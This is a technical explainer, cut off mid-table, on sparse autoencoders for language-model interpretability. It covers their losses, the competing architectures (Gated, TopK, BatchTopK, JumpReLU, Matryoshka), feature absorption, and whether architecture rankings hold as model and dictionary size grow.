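# Whether sparse autoencoder comparisons hold across model and dictionary size

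## What sparse autoencoders are and how they are ranked

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use SAEs to look for the concepts a language model represents. Later papers mostly cite two sources for the method: *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024) by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues.

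Since then, researchers have proposed competing designs, or architectures. They have mostly ranked these by how closely an SAE can reproduce the model's internal state using only a few directions at a time, and mostly on small or mid-sized models with a limited range of SAE sizes. The architecture that ranks best in these tests may not be best on a larger model, with a larger SAE, or in practical use.

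### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, and the intermediate values are the model's activations. Many SAE comparisons use activations from the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the running sum of a token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output to it, so everything one layer passes to another goes through the residual stream. This sum has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

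Interpreting a network neuron by neuron works badly because a single neuron can be "polysemantic", meaning that it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. In a small language model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to interpret this way because its individual coordinates have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would behave exactly as before.

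One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the text, such as "this is in French") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, so the feature directions must overlap. The overlap does limited damage as long as few features are present at once, and many features are rare. For example, Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data that Bricken and colleagues used. Their SAE still learned a unit for it. Of the tokens on which that unit was active, 81% were in Arabic script, rising to 98% where it was strongly active. The neuron that correlated best with the unit responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

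Sparsity also makes it possible to undo superposition. Recovering thousands of feature strengths from a vector of a few hundred numbers is generally impossible because there are more unknowns than measurements, but it becomes feasible if nearly all of the strengths are zero.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Early papers used "feature" both for what the language model represents and for what the SAE learns. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs from Google DeepMind, distinguishes the two by calling the SAE's learned units "latents". The distinction matters here because an SAE can score well even when its latents don't match the model's features.

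The original architecture is the ReLU SAE. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, set it out as a pair of functions. The encoder turns an activation vector into latent strengths:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

The decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation vector:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

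Here *x* is the activation vector, with *n* entries, and *f(x)* is a list of *M* latent strengths, where *M* is much larger than *n*. Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ determines which inputs activate one latent, and the vector $b_{enc}$ shifts the point at which each latent activates. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or has a positive strength. The matrix $W_{dec}$ has one column per latent, and column *i*, called $d_i$, is the direction that latent *i* adds to the reconstruction. The vector $b_{dec}$ is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is this offset plus the sum of each active latent's strength times its direction.

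Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 norm of the latent strengths, which equals their sum because none is negative. The experimenter chooses λ, which sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

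The experimenter wants to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. The penalty therefore uses the sum of the strengths instead. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would halve this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues hold every $d_i$ at length one.

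The penalty also favors strengths that are too low, and that fix does not prevent this. Suppose an SAE has a single latent with the right direction and a correct strength of 1, and λ = 1. With strength *f* the loss is (1 − *f*)² + *f*, which is lowest at *f* = 1/2, half the correct strength. This bias, called shrinkage, is one reason for the newer architectures (Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and others), which change the rule for which latents are active, the loss, or both.

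### The measures

Dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents, *M*. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes dictionaries of up to 16 million latents trained on the residual stream of GPT-4.

L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Lower means sparser.

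Reconstruction error is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$, the first part of the loss. On its own the figure is hard to carry from one place to another, since the size of raw activations can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. So researchers often divide it by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation vector $\bar{x}$. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

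$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no better than the trivial guess.

Both of these treat every error of a given size alike, whether or not it affects what the language model writes. Loss recovered is a measure of the effect on the model itself. The experimenter runs the model three times on the same text: untouched, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and with the activation set to zero. Each run yields a cross-entropy loss (CE), which is high when the model gives low probability to the token that actually comes next. Then

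$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{SAE} - CE_{original}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{original}}$$

If the three losses were 2.0 for the untouched model, 2.5 with the SAE and 12.0 with zeros, loss recovered would be 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%.

A high percentage can overstate an SAE's quality because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The baseline also varies between papers. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that some researchers substitute the average activation instead of zeros, and that the resulting percentages need separate interpretation. Lieberum and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting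 the increase in loss directly.

When SAEs are compared on the same model, layer and text, they all share the same baseline, so changing it changes the size of the gaps between architectures but not their ranking. The baseline does matter when comparing the size of gaps across models.

### The frontier

Sparsity and fidelity have to be judged together, because an SAE can nearly always improve one by worsening the other. For example, reconstruction improves when more latents are allowed to be active. Researchers therefore fix the dictionary size, train a series of SAEs that differ only in λ (or whatever setting controls sparsity in that architecture), and plot fidelity against L0. The curve through the best points is the sparsity–fidelity frontier. One architecture is a Pareto improvement over another if its curve is better at every L0. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the L0 chosen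 for the comparison.

Dictionary size has to stay fixed or be accounted for, because a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach. Gao and colleagues call comparisons of error across widths unfair for this reason. In their extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would have the best possible frontier, with perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 1, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

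The frontier became the standard test largely because researchers had no better one. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work, found none satisfactory, and relied instead on a mix of signals, including inspecting latents by hand. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose benchmark *SAEBench* scores SAEs on eight measures, call the frontier "necessary but not sufficient".

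### Three questions about a ranking

A paper that finds one architecture better than another has found an order at certain dictionary sizes, on certain models, by certain scores. Readers tend to carry the order over to other settings, and there are three different ways of doing so:

- Does the order stay the same when the dictionary grows?
- Does it stay the same when the language model grows?
- Does it stay the same when a real task, such as detecting a concept or changing the model's behaviour, replaces the score?

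An architecture could pass any one of these tests and fail the others. As a dictionary grows, a broad latent can split into narrower ones, or a general latent can stop activating on cases where a more specific latent now activates instead. These changes may not affect every architecture equally. Even with the same model and dictionaries, the ranking can change on a real task if the score used to rank the architectures was a poor measure of usefulness.

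Model size is hard to vary on its own. Gao and colleagues found that with the number of active latents held constant, larger models in the GPT-4 family need more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Moving to a larger model while keeping the dictionary at 65,000 latents therefore effectively shrinks the dictionary. Researchers can't scale the dictionary to match because nobody knows how many features each model has. The meaning of a score can also change with model size. For example, a test of whether an SAE isolates the concept of a profession depends on the model having a clear representation of professions, and a very small model may not have one.

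All three questions are about how the architectures rank against each other. The ranking could hold even if every architecture got worse at some task as dictionaries grew. It could also hold while the gaps between architectures shrank toward zero, and then the choice of architecture would matter little.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. For example, a researcher might rank five architectures, A to E, on a small model and again on a large one, and find that only C and D trade places.

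| Architecture | Rank on small model | Rank on large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Kendall's coefficient, written τ, comes from counting pairs. Five architectures make ten pairs. Nine of them stand in the same order both times and one pair, C and D, has flipped, so τ = (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's coefficient, ρ, comes from how far each item moved. With *d* for the change in an item's rank, *n* for the number of items, and no ties, the formula is

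$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

C and D each moved one place, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Both coefficients are 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, and average zero when the orders are unrelated. They differ when a single item moves a long way. If A fell from first to last and the rest each moved up one, τ would be 0.2 and ρ would be 0.

With so few items, τ can be high by chance. Five architectures have 120 possible orders, and five of those either match a given ranking or differ from it by one swap of neighbors. Two unrelated rankings would therefore reach a τ of 0.8 or more about 4% of the time. With three architectures, they would agree perfectly one time in six.

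The coefficients also ignore the size of the gaps between scores. C and D may have differed by less than the reseed noise, the amount a score changes between evaluations of the same SAE with different random seeds. In that case, their swap carries no information. Swapping A and B also lowers τ by the same 0.2 as swapping D and E, but only the swap of A and B changes which architecture a laboratory would pick.

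### Why researchers choose on small models

Researchers choose between SAEs on small models because training them on large models takes a lot of compute and storage. Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of the 27B. Its main release has more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 22 million gigabytes.

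Repeating a large training run for every candidate architecture would multiply the compute required, so researchers compare architectures on a smaller scale. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on 500 million tokens, using Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Bricken and colleagues used a one-layer model partly because small dictionaries take little compute to train, which let them tune their settings quickly.

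Lieberum and colleagues had to choose one architecture for Gemma Scope before they began. They chose JumpReLU because earlier work had shown it to be a slight Pareto improvement over the alternatives and because it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. Public suites are useful largely because researchers outside the large companies cannot afford to train their own SAEs, so anyone who builds on Gemma Scope inherits that choice. Its makers hope it will help with work such as detecting and fixing hallucinations, explaining unexpected behaviour, and preventing deception by autonomous AI agents. JumpReLU's slight advantage provides little support for such work unless it carries over to the models and tasks in question.

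## How the competing architectures work

Most newer architectures began as attempts to fix the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in ReLU SAEs. They differ mainly in how they determine which latents are active.

### Shrinkage

The earlier example of an SAE with a single latent extends to any strength and any λ. If the latent should have strength *x* and the SAE gives it strength *a*, the loss is

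$$(x - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The slope of this expression is −2(*x* − *a*) + λ, which is zero at *a* = *x* − λ/2. If *x* is below λ/2, the best choice is *a* = 0. The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from every active latent, which is a larger share of a weak latent than of a strong one. With λ = 1, a latent that should have strength 4 gets 3.5, and one that should have strength 0.4 turns off.

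A sparser SAE needs a larger λ, which makes the shrinkage worse. In the paper that introduced Gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with a ratio γ. Dividing all of an SAE's reconstructions by γ brings them as close to the original activations as any single rescaling can, so an SAE without shrinkage has γ = 1. On the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, one of their ReLU SAEs with an L0 of 46 had a γ of 0.87, and one with an L0 of 10 had a γ of 0.77, which means the sparser SAE's reconstructions should have been about 30% larger.

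Correcting the strengths after training helps only a little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took ReLU SAEs trained on a one-layer model, froze their directions, and learned a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs. Gao and colleagues kept each token's active latents fixed and searched for the best strengths. This closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. The L1 penalty therefore seems to harm the choice of latents and directions as well as the strengths.

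### One threshold with two jobs

Even without an L1 penalty, the ReLU encoder would have another problem. It uses the same bias to determine when a latent turns on and to set the zero point from which it measures the latent's strength.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a thought experiment about a feature that is present half the time. When the feature is absent, interference from other features makes the pre-activation (the latent's value before the ReLU) vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. When it is present, the pre-activation varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU with a threshold of 0 fires in half of the cases where the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to 16%, but it also subtracts 1 from every value that passes, so a typical value of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the output corrects the average but exaggerates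 the differences, so 1.5 becomes 1 and 2.5 becomes 3. It would be better to turn the latent on at 1 and then output the whole pre-activation, which a ReLU cannot do.

### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE makes the two decisions separately:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbf{1}\big[\pi_{gate}(x) > 0\big] \odot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{mag}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{mag}\big)$$

$$\pi_{gate}(x) = W_{gate}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{gate}$$

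The first factor determines whether each latent fires (1) or not (0), the second gives its strength, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. Two separate encoder matrices would add many parameters, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues set each row of $W_{mag}$ to the same row of $W_{gate}$ multiplied by $e^{r}$, with a learned $r$ for each latent. Both factors then use the same direction in activation space, with different scales and offsets.

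The gate is hard to train because, like a count of active latents, it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The loss works around this with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}(\tilde f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{frozen}(\mathrm{ReLU}(\pi_{gate}(x))) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term of the gated SAE's loss is the usual reconstruction error. The second applies an L1 penalty to the positive gate values but not to the feature strengths. With only these two terms, training would drive all the gate values to zero or below. The third term prevents this by penalizing the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from the positive gate values. The L1 penalty still shrinks the gate values, but the trained SAE uses only their signs.

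Freezing the copy stops the L1 penalty from affecting the decoder's directions, and performance fell when Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the third term change those directions. On the same layer of Gemma-7B as before, a Gated SAE with an L0 of 10 had a γ of 1.003, so it had essentially no shrinkage. The frozen copy requires a second pass through the decoder, which adds 50% to the compute for each training step.

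With shared rows, the two decisions reduce to one threshold. Ignore $b_{dec}$, let *w* be a latent's row of $W_{gate}$, and write *z* for its strength before the ReLU, so that $z = e^{r} w \cdot x + b_{mag}$. The gate opens when $w \cdot x + b_{gate} > 0$. Multiplying by $e^{r}$ and substituting *z* turns this condition into

$$z > \theta, \qquad \theta = b_{mag} - e^{r} b_{gate}$$

Each latent in a trained Gated SAE outputs zero when its pre-activation *z* is below a threshold θ, and outputs *z* when it is above. This is the JumpReLU activation function, so trained Gated and JumpReLU SAEs compute the same kind of function. When one outperforms the other, the difference comes from how they were trained.

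### TopK SAEs

Gao and colleagues drop the penalty altogether. Their TopK encoder keeps the *k* largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

This loss has no term that favors smaller strengths, so it causes no shrinkage. When Gao and colleagues searched for strengths that gave better reconstructions, the ReLU SAEs' values tended to rise, but the TopK SAEs' values did not. The experimenter also sets L0 directly by choosing *k*, whereas a ReLU SAE requires trying several values of λ to reach the desired L0.

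A latent that never ranks among the top *k* affects neither the reconstruction nor the loss, so training has no way to improve it. Such latents are called dead. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died. They start each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, and they add an auxiliary loss called AuxK. During training, they flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens. For each token they then take the highest-ranking flagged latents, typically 512 of them, and train these to reconstruct the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ that the live latents left behind:

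$$\mathcal{L}_{aux} = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

This term typically has a weight of 1/32 in the total loss and adds about 10% to the compute. With both measures, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

TopK gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how much the text at that point contains, which Gao and colleagues call "likely suboptimal". A TopK SAE also adapts to the *k* used in training. Raising *k* afterwards reduces the error slightly at first, then makes it much worse. Training on the loss for *k* plus one eighth of the loss for 4*k* fixes this, but gives slightly worse results at *k* itself.

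### BatchTopK SAEs

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens. For a batch of *n* tokens, the encoder keeps the *n* × *k* largest pre-activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. Each token uses *k* latents on average, but some can use more than others. The loss is the same as for TopK, including AuxK.

In one such SAE, some tokens used a single latent and others used more than 80. Many of the tokens that used very few latents were the special marker at the start of a text, whose activation carries little information. A TopK SAE would have used *k* latents for that marker, as for every other token.

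Under this rule, whether a latent fires on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch, which is a problem once training is over. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with a fixed threshold after training. They record the smallest activation that survives in each of a number of batches and set the threshold to the average. A latent then fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds the threshold, which is the same for all latents.

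### JumpReLU SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own threshold $\theta_i$ and learn it during training. The activation function is

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

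Here $\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$ is the number of latents active on the token. An active latent adds λ to the loss whether its strength is 1 or 100, so the penalty gives no reason to shrink it. If the latents' directions are perpendicular, so that they don't interfere, dropping a latent of strength *a* adds *a*² to the error and removes λ from the penalty. Keeping it therefore lowers the loss when *a* exceeds √λ. With λ = 0.25, the ideal threshold is 0.5. Interference raises or lowers the best threshold for individual latents, which is why each has its own.

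The difficulty is finding those thresholds. For any one token, moving a threshold slightly almost never changes the loss, because it matters only if the pre-activation happens to lie in between. The average loss over many tokens does change smoothly, since each small move switches off a few more of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of this average from tokens whose pre-activations lie close to the threshold. For latent *i* and a batch of *N* tokens, the estimate is

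$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \big(I_i(x_t) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_t) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

In this formula, $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation and $d_i$ is its direction. *K* equals 1 if the pre-activation is inside a window of width ε centred on the threshold, and 0 otherwise. $I_i$ measures how much worse the reconstruction would be without the latent at that point, and λ is the sparsity penalty the SAE would avoid by turning the latent off. Training raises the threshold if $I_i$ is less than λ on these borderline tokens, and lowers it if $I_i$ is greater.

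When computing gradients, the training code replaces the true derivative, which is zero, with an invented one. This technique is called a straight-through estimator. The invented derivative affects only the thresholds. The count penalty gives the other parameters no gradient, so they train purely for reconstruction, as in a TopK SAE.

The method adds two settings, the initial threshold and the window width ε. A window that is too narrow catches few tokens and gives noisy estimates, while one that is too wide gives biased estimates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose ε = 0.001 after scaling the activations to a mean square of 1. In addition, λ determines L0 only indirectly. Bussmann and colleagues object that comparisons with JumpReLU have therefore sometimes been between SAEs with quite different L0s. However, *Jumping Ahead* offers an alternative penalty, $\lambda(\lVert f(x) \rVert_0 /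 L_0^{target} - 1)^2$, which trains the SAE toward a chosen L0.

### The same pre-activations under each rule

Suppose that five latents, A to E, have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.6, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5 on some token. To keep the arithmetic simple, let their directions be perpendicular and let the correct strength be the pre-activation itself wherever it is positive. The settings are as follows:

- **ReLU:** λ = 1, so training has lowered every bias by 0.5.
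- **Gated:** every gate opens at 0.5.
- **TopK:** *k* = 2.
- **BatchTopK:** *k* = 2, and the batch has one other token, with pre-activations of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.6.
- **JumpReLU:** the thresholds are 0.5, 2.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | Gated | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
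| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| E | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Active latents | | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The ReLU SAE picks the same latents as the Gated SAE and underestimates all their activations. TopK discards C, but on the batch's other token it would keep a latent with a pre-activation of only 0.3 to fill its second place. BatchTopK gives that place to C instead. JumpReLU discards B and keeps the weaker D, because B has a high threshold and D a low one. A Gated SAE could do the same if its gates opened at different points, but TopK and BatchTopK could not, because they rank latents by pre-activation alone.

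All four newer rules amount to a threshold above which a latent keeps its full strength. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs have one threshold per latent, TopK in effect has one per token, and BatchTopK at inference has a single threshold for all latents and tokens.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Even with the strengths fixed, the latents may not correspond to the model's features. Features often form hierarchies, and the sparsest description of a hierarchy can be misleading.

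Feature splitting is the milder problem. A small dictionary may have one latent for punctuation marks, where a larger one has separate latents for periods, commas and question marks. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a Gemma Scope SAE with two latents for words beginning with L, one for upper case and one for lower case. They point out that this need not be a problem, since both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction may be useful. However, if the language model itself uses a general "punctuation" feature, a dictionary with only the specific latents has no single latent for it.

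In feature absorption, the general latent survives but has exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues use the example that being a pig implies being a mammal. Suppose that the model has a "mammal" direction *m* and a "pig" direction *p*, perpendicular and of length one, so that a mention of a cow produces *m* and a mention of a pig produces *m* + *p*. (The cow's own feature does not matter here.) An SAE with two latents can describe this in two ways:

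| Mention | Without absorption | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cow (*m*) | "mammal" fires and writes *m*: 1 active | "mammal except pig" fires and writes *m*: 1 active |
| Pig (*m* + *p*) | "mammal" writes *m*, "pig" writes *p*: 2 active | "pig" fires and writes *m* + *p*: 1 active |

Both versions reconstruct every mention perfectly. Across 100 mentions of mammals, 20 of them of pigs, the version without absorption has 120 latent activations and the version with absorption has 100. Absorption lowers the average from 1.2 to 1.0 active latents per mention, so the SAE with the misleading "mammal" latent does better on the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

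Chanin and colleagues prove a general version for the L1 penalty. Let δ measure absorption from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The child's latent writes *p* + δ*m*, and on pigs the parent's latent fires with strength 1 − δ. The two contributions add up to *m* + *p* for every δ, so the reconstruction is always perfect. If a share $p_{11}$ of tokens has both features and a share $p_{10}$ has only the parent, the average L1 cost is

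$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as δ rises. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than one. Holding its length at one, as many ReLU SAEs do, weakens the effect without removing it: the cost on a pig token becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to about 1.41. L0 behaves differently, because the parent's latent counts as active until its strength reaches zero, so it drops only when absorption is complete.

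Training still favors absorption when the L1 penalty is removed. Chanin and colleagues found clear absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no such penalty, on an artificial dataset with 12 features. BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active across a batch, so when absorption turns one off, the SAE can use another to reduce its error elsewhere.

Their other artificial experiments suggest that hierarchy among features causes absorption. A ReLU SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature (the child) occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied from case to case, its latent still fired alongside the child, but at 0.22 instead of 1.

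The same thing happens in real language models. One Gemma Scope latent appears to detect words beginning with S, but it does not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fires instead. Its direction has about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about the same amount of that component. When the model was asked for the word's first letter, switching this latent off sharply reduced the model's preference for S. That effect disappeared when only the "starts with S" component was removed from the latent beforehand. Someone who used the main latent to detect words beginning with S would miss "short" without knowing it, and a latent for detecting deceptive behaviour could have similar gaps.

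A larger dictionary has more room for specific latents, which creates more opportunities for absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. They also describe a related distortion, feature composition, in which an SAE learns a single latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for the colour and the shape.

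*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" in another sense, for when a general latent replaces the specific ones and the distinctions between them disappear. It derives the penalty above which this gives a lower loss, λ = α²*k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* children are active and each differs from the shared direction by α. The formula follows from comparing the two losses. With three children and α = 0.5, separate latents add 3λ to the loss, while one shared latent adds λ plus an error of 3 × 0.25. The two are equal at λ = 0.375. A strong enough penalty can therefore make an SAE lose the specific features, while absorption in Chanin and colleagues' sense damages the general one.

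### Matryoshka SAEs

The Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, is a response to splitting and absorption. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own. The experimenter picks a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, where the last is the whole dictionary, and adds up the errors for all of them:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m_i} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{aux}$$

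Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m_i$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{aux}$ is the AuxK loss. Only the loss changes, so one can combine this method with any of the rules for choosing active latents. Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B.

The pig example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the first latent, and the next size contains both. In the smallest dictionary, the first latent has to reduce the error as much as possible without the second. A latent that writes *m* on all 100 mentions of mammals reduces the error by 1 on each, or 100 in total. A latent that writes *m* + *p* only on pigs reduces it by 2 on each of 20 mentions, or 40 in total. Training therefore favours "mammal" as the first latent.

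If "mammal" fires on a pig, the first latent alone leaves an error of 1 (the missing *p*), and both latents together leave none. If absorption keeps "mammal" off, the first latent alone leaves an error of 2. Absorption still saves one active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss on every pig token, an increase that doesn't occur in an ordinary SAE.

The protection is incomplete because training still favors absorption when having one fewer active latent lowers the loss more than the added error raises it. The protection also requires a size boundary between the parent and child latents. If both are among the first $m_1$ latents, every reconstruction includes both, and absorption adds no error, as before. Bussmann and colleagues tried a version that draws new sizes at random for each batch, so that no two latents are always on the same side of every boundary. In an artificial test with a tree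 of features, this version's parent latents kept firing alongside their children, while those of an ordinary SAE did not. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also notes that the Matryoshka method does not remove all the problems.

A Matryoshka SAE reconstructs somewhat less accurately from its full dictionary, because the early latents must contribute to several reconstructions at once. This puts it at a disadvantage on the measure that researchers have mostly used to rank architectures.

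### What could change with scale

These mechanisms give several reasons why an order found at one size might not hold at another.

The fixed *k* of a TopK SAE matters more when tokens vary more in how many features they contain. If this variation grows with the size of the language model, TopK should fall behind BatchTopK and JumpReLU on larger models.

Thresholds become harder to learn in a wide dictionary. At an L0 of 64, the average latent fires on one token in 256 in a dictionary of 16,384, but on only one in 16,384 in a dictionary of about a million. Only tokens that fall in a JumpReLU threshold's narrow window update it, so with the same training data, each threshold would probably get far fewer updates in the wider dictionary. BatchTopK avoids this by using one threshold for all latents, which may fit individual latents less well. In the JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues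 report that their default settings carried over quite reliably to other models and layers, which is better evidence for transfer across model sizes than across dictionary widths.

Dead latents can make the stated dictionary size misleading. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Small changes in training can matter as much as width. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list ReLU SAEs with 196,608 latents each, all trained on layer 20 of Gemma-7B. In one of them, 99.9% of the latents were alive. In another, trained with a slightly lower λ and a higher learning rate, only 3.1% (about 6,100) were. They found few patterns in which runs had many dead latents. A comparison "at the same dictionary size" can therefore be between an SAE whose latents are nearly all alive and one whose latents are nearly all dead. An architecture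 that handles dead latents well may gain an advantage at large widths that has little to do with its activation rule.

As dictionaries grow, Matryoshka SAEs' disadvantage in reconstruction and their advantage on tasks that need general concepts could both increase. A wider dictionary gives ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs more specific latents, which improve their tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction, including by absorption. Matryoshka training gives up some of that improvement to keep the general latents intact.

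## What the first comparisons measured, from GPT-2 to GPT-4

Four papers from 2024 introduced Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, and each compared its new architecture with some existing ones. The papers used different language models, dictionary sizes and training budgets, and no two tested the same set of architectures.

| Paper | Architectures compared | Models and layers | Latents | L0 | Training tokens |
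|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated: Rajamanoharan and colleagues | ReLU, Gated | A one-layer model; Pythia-2.8B, 5 layers; Gemma-7B, 4 layers | Mostly 131,072 (Gated) and 196,608 (ReLU) | Mostly 2 to 200 | 1.2 to 1.6 billion |
| TopK: Gao and colleagues | ReLU, ProLU, Gated, TopK | GPT-2 small, layer 8; one check on GPT-4 | 32,768 and 131,072; up to 16 million for TopK alone | A range, and fixed at 128 | 38 to 51 billion for the older architectures |
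| JumpReLU: Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gated (two versions), TopK, JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | 131,072 | About 20 to 150 | 8 billion |
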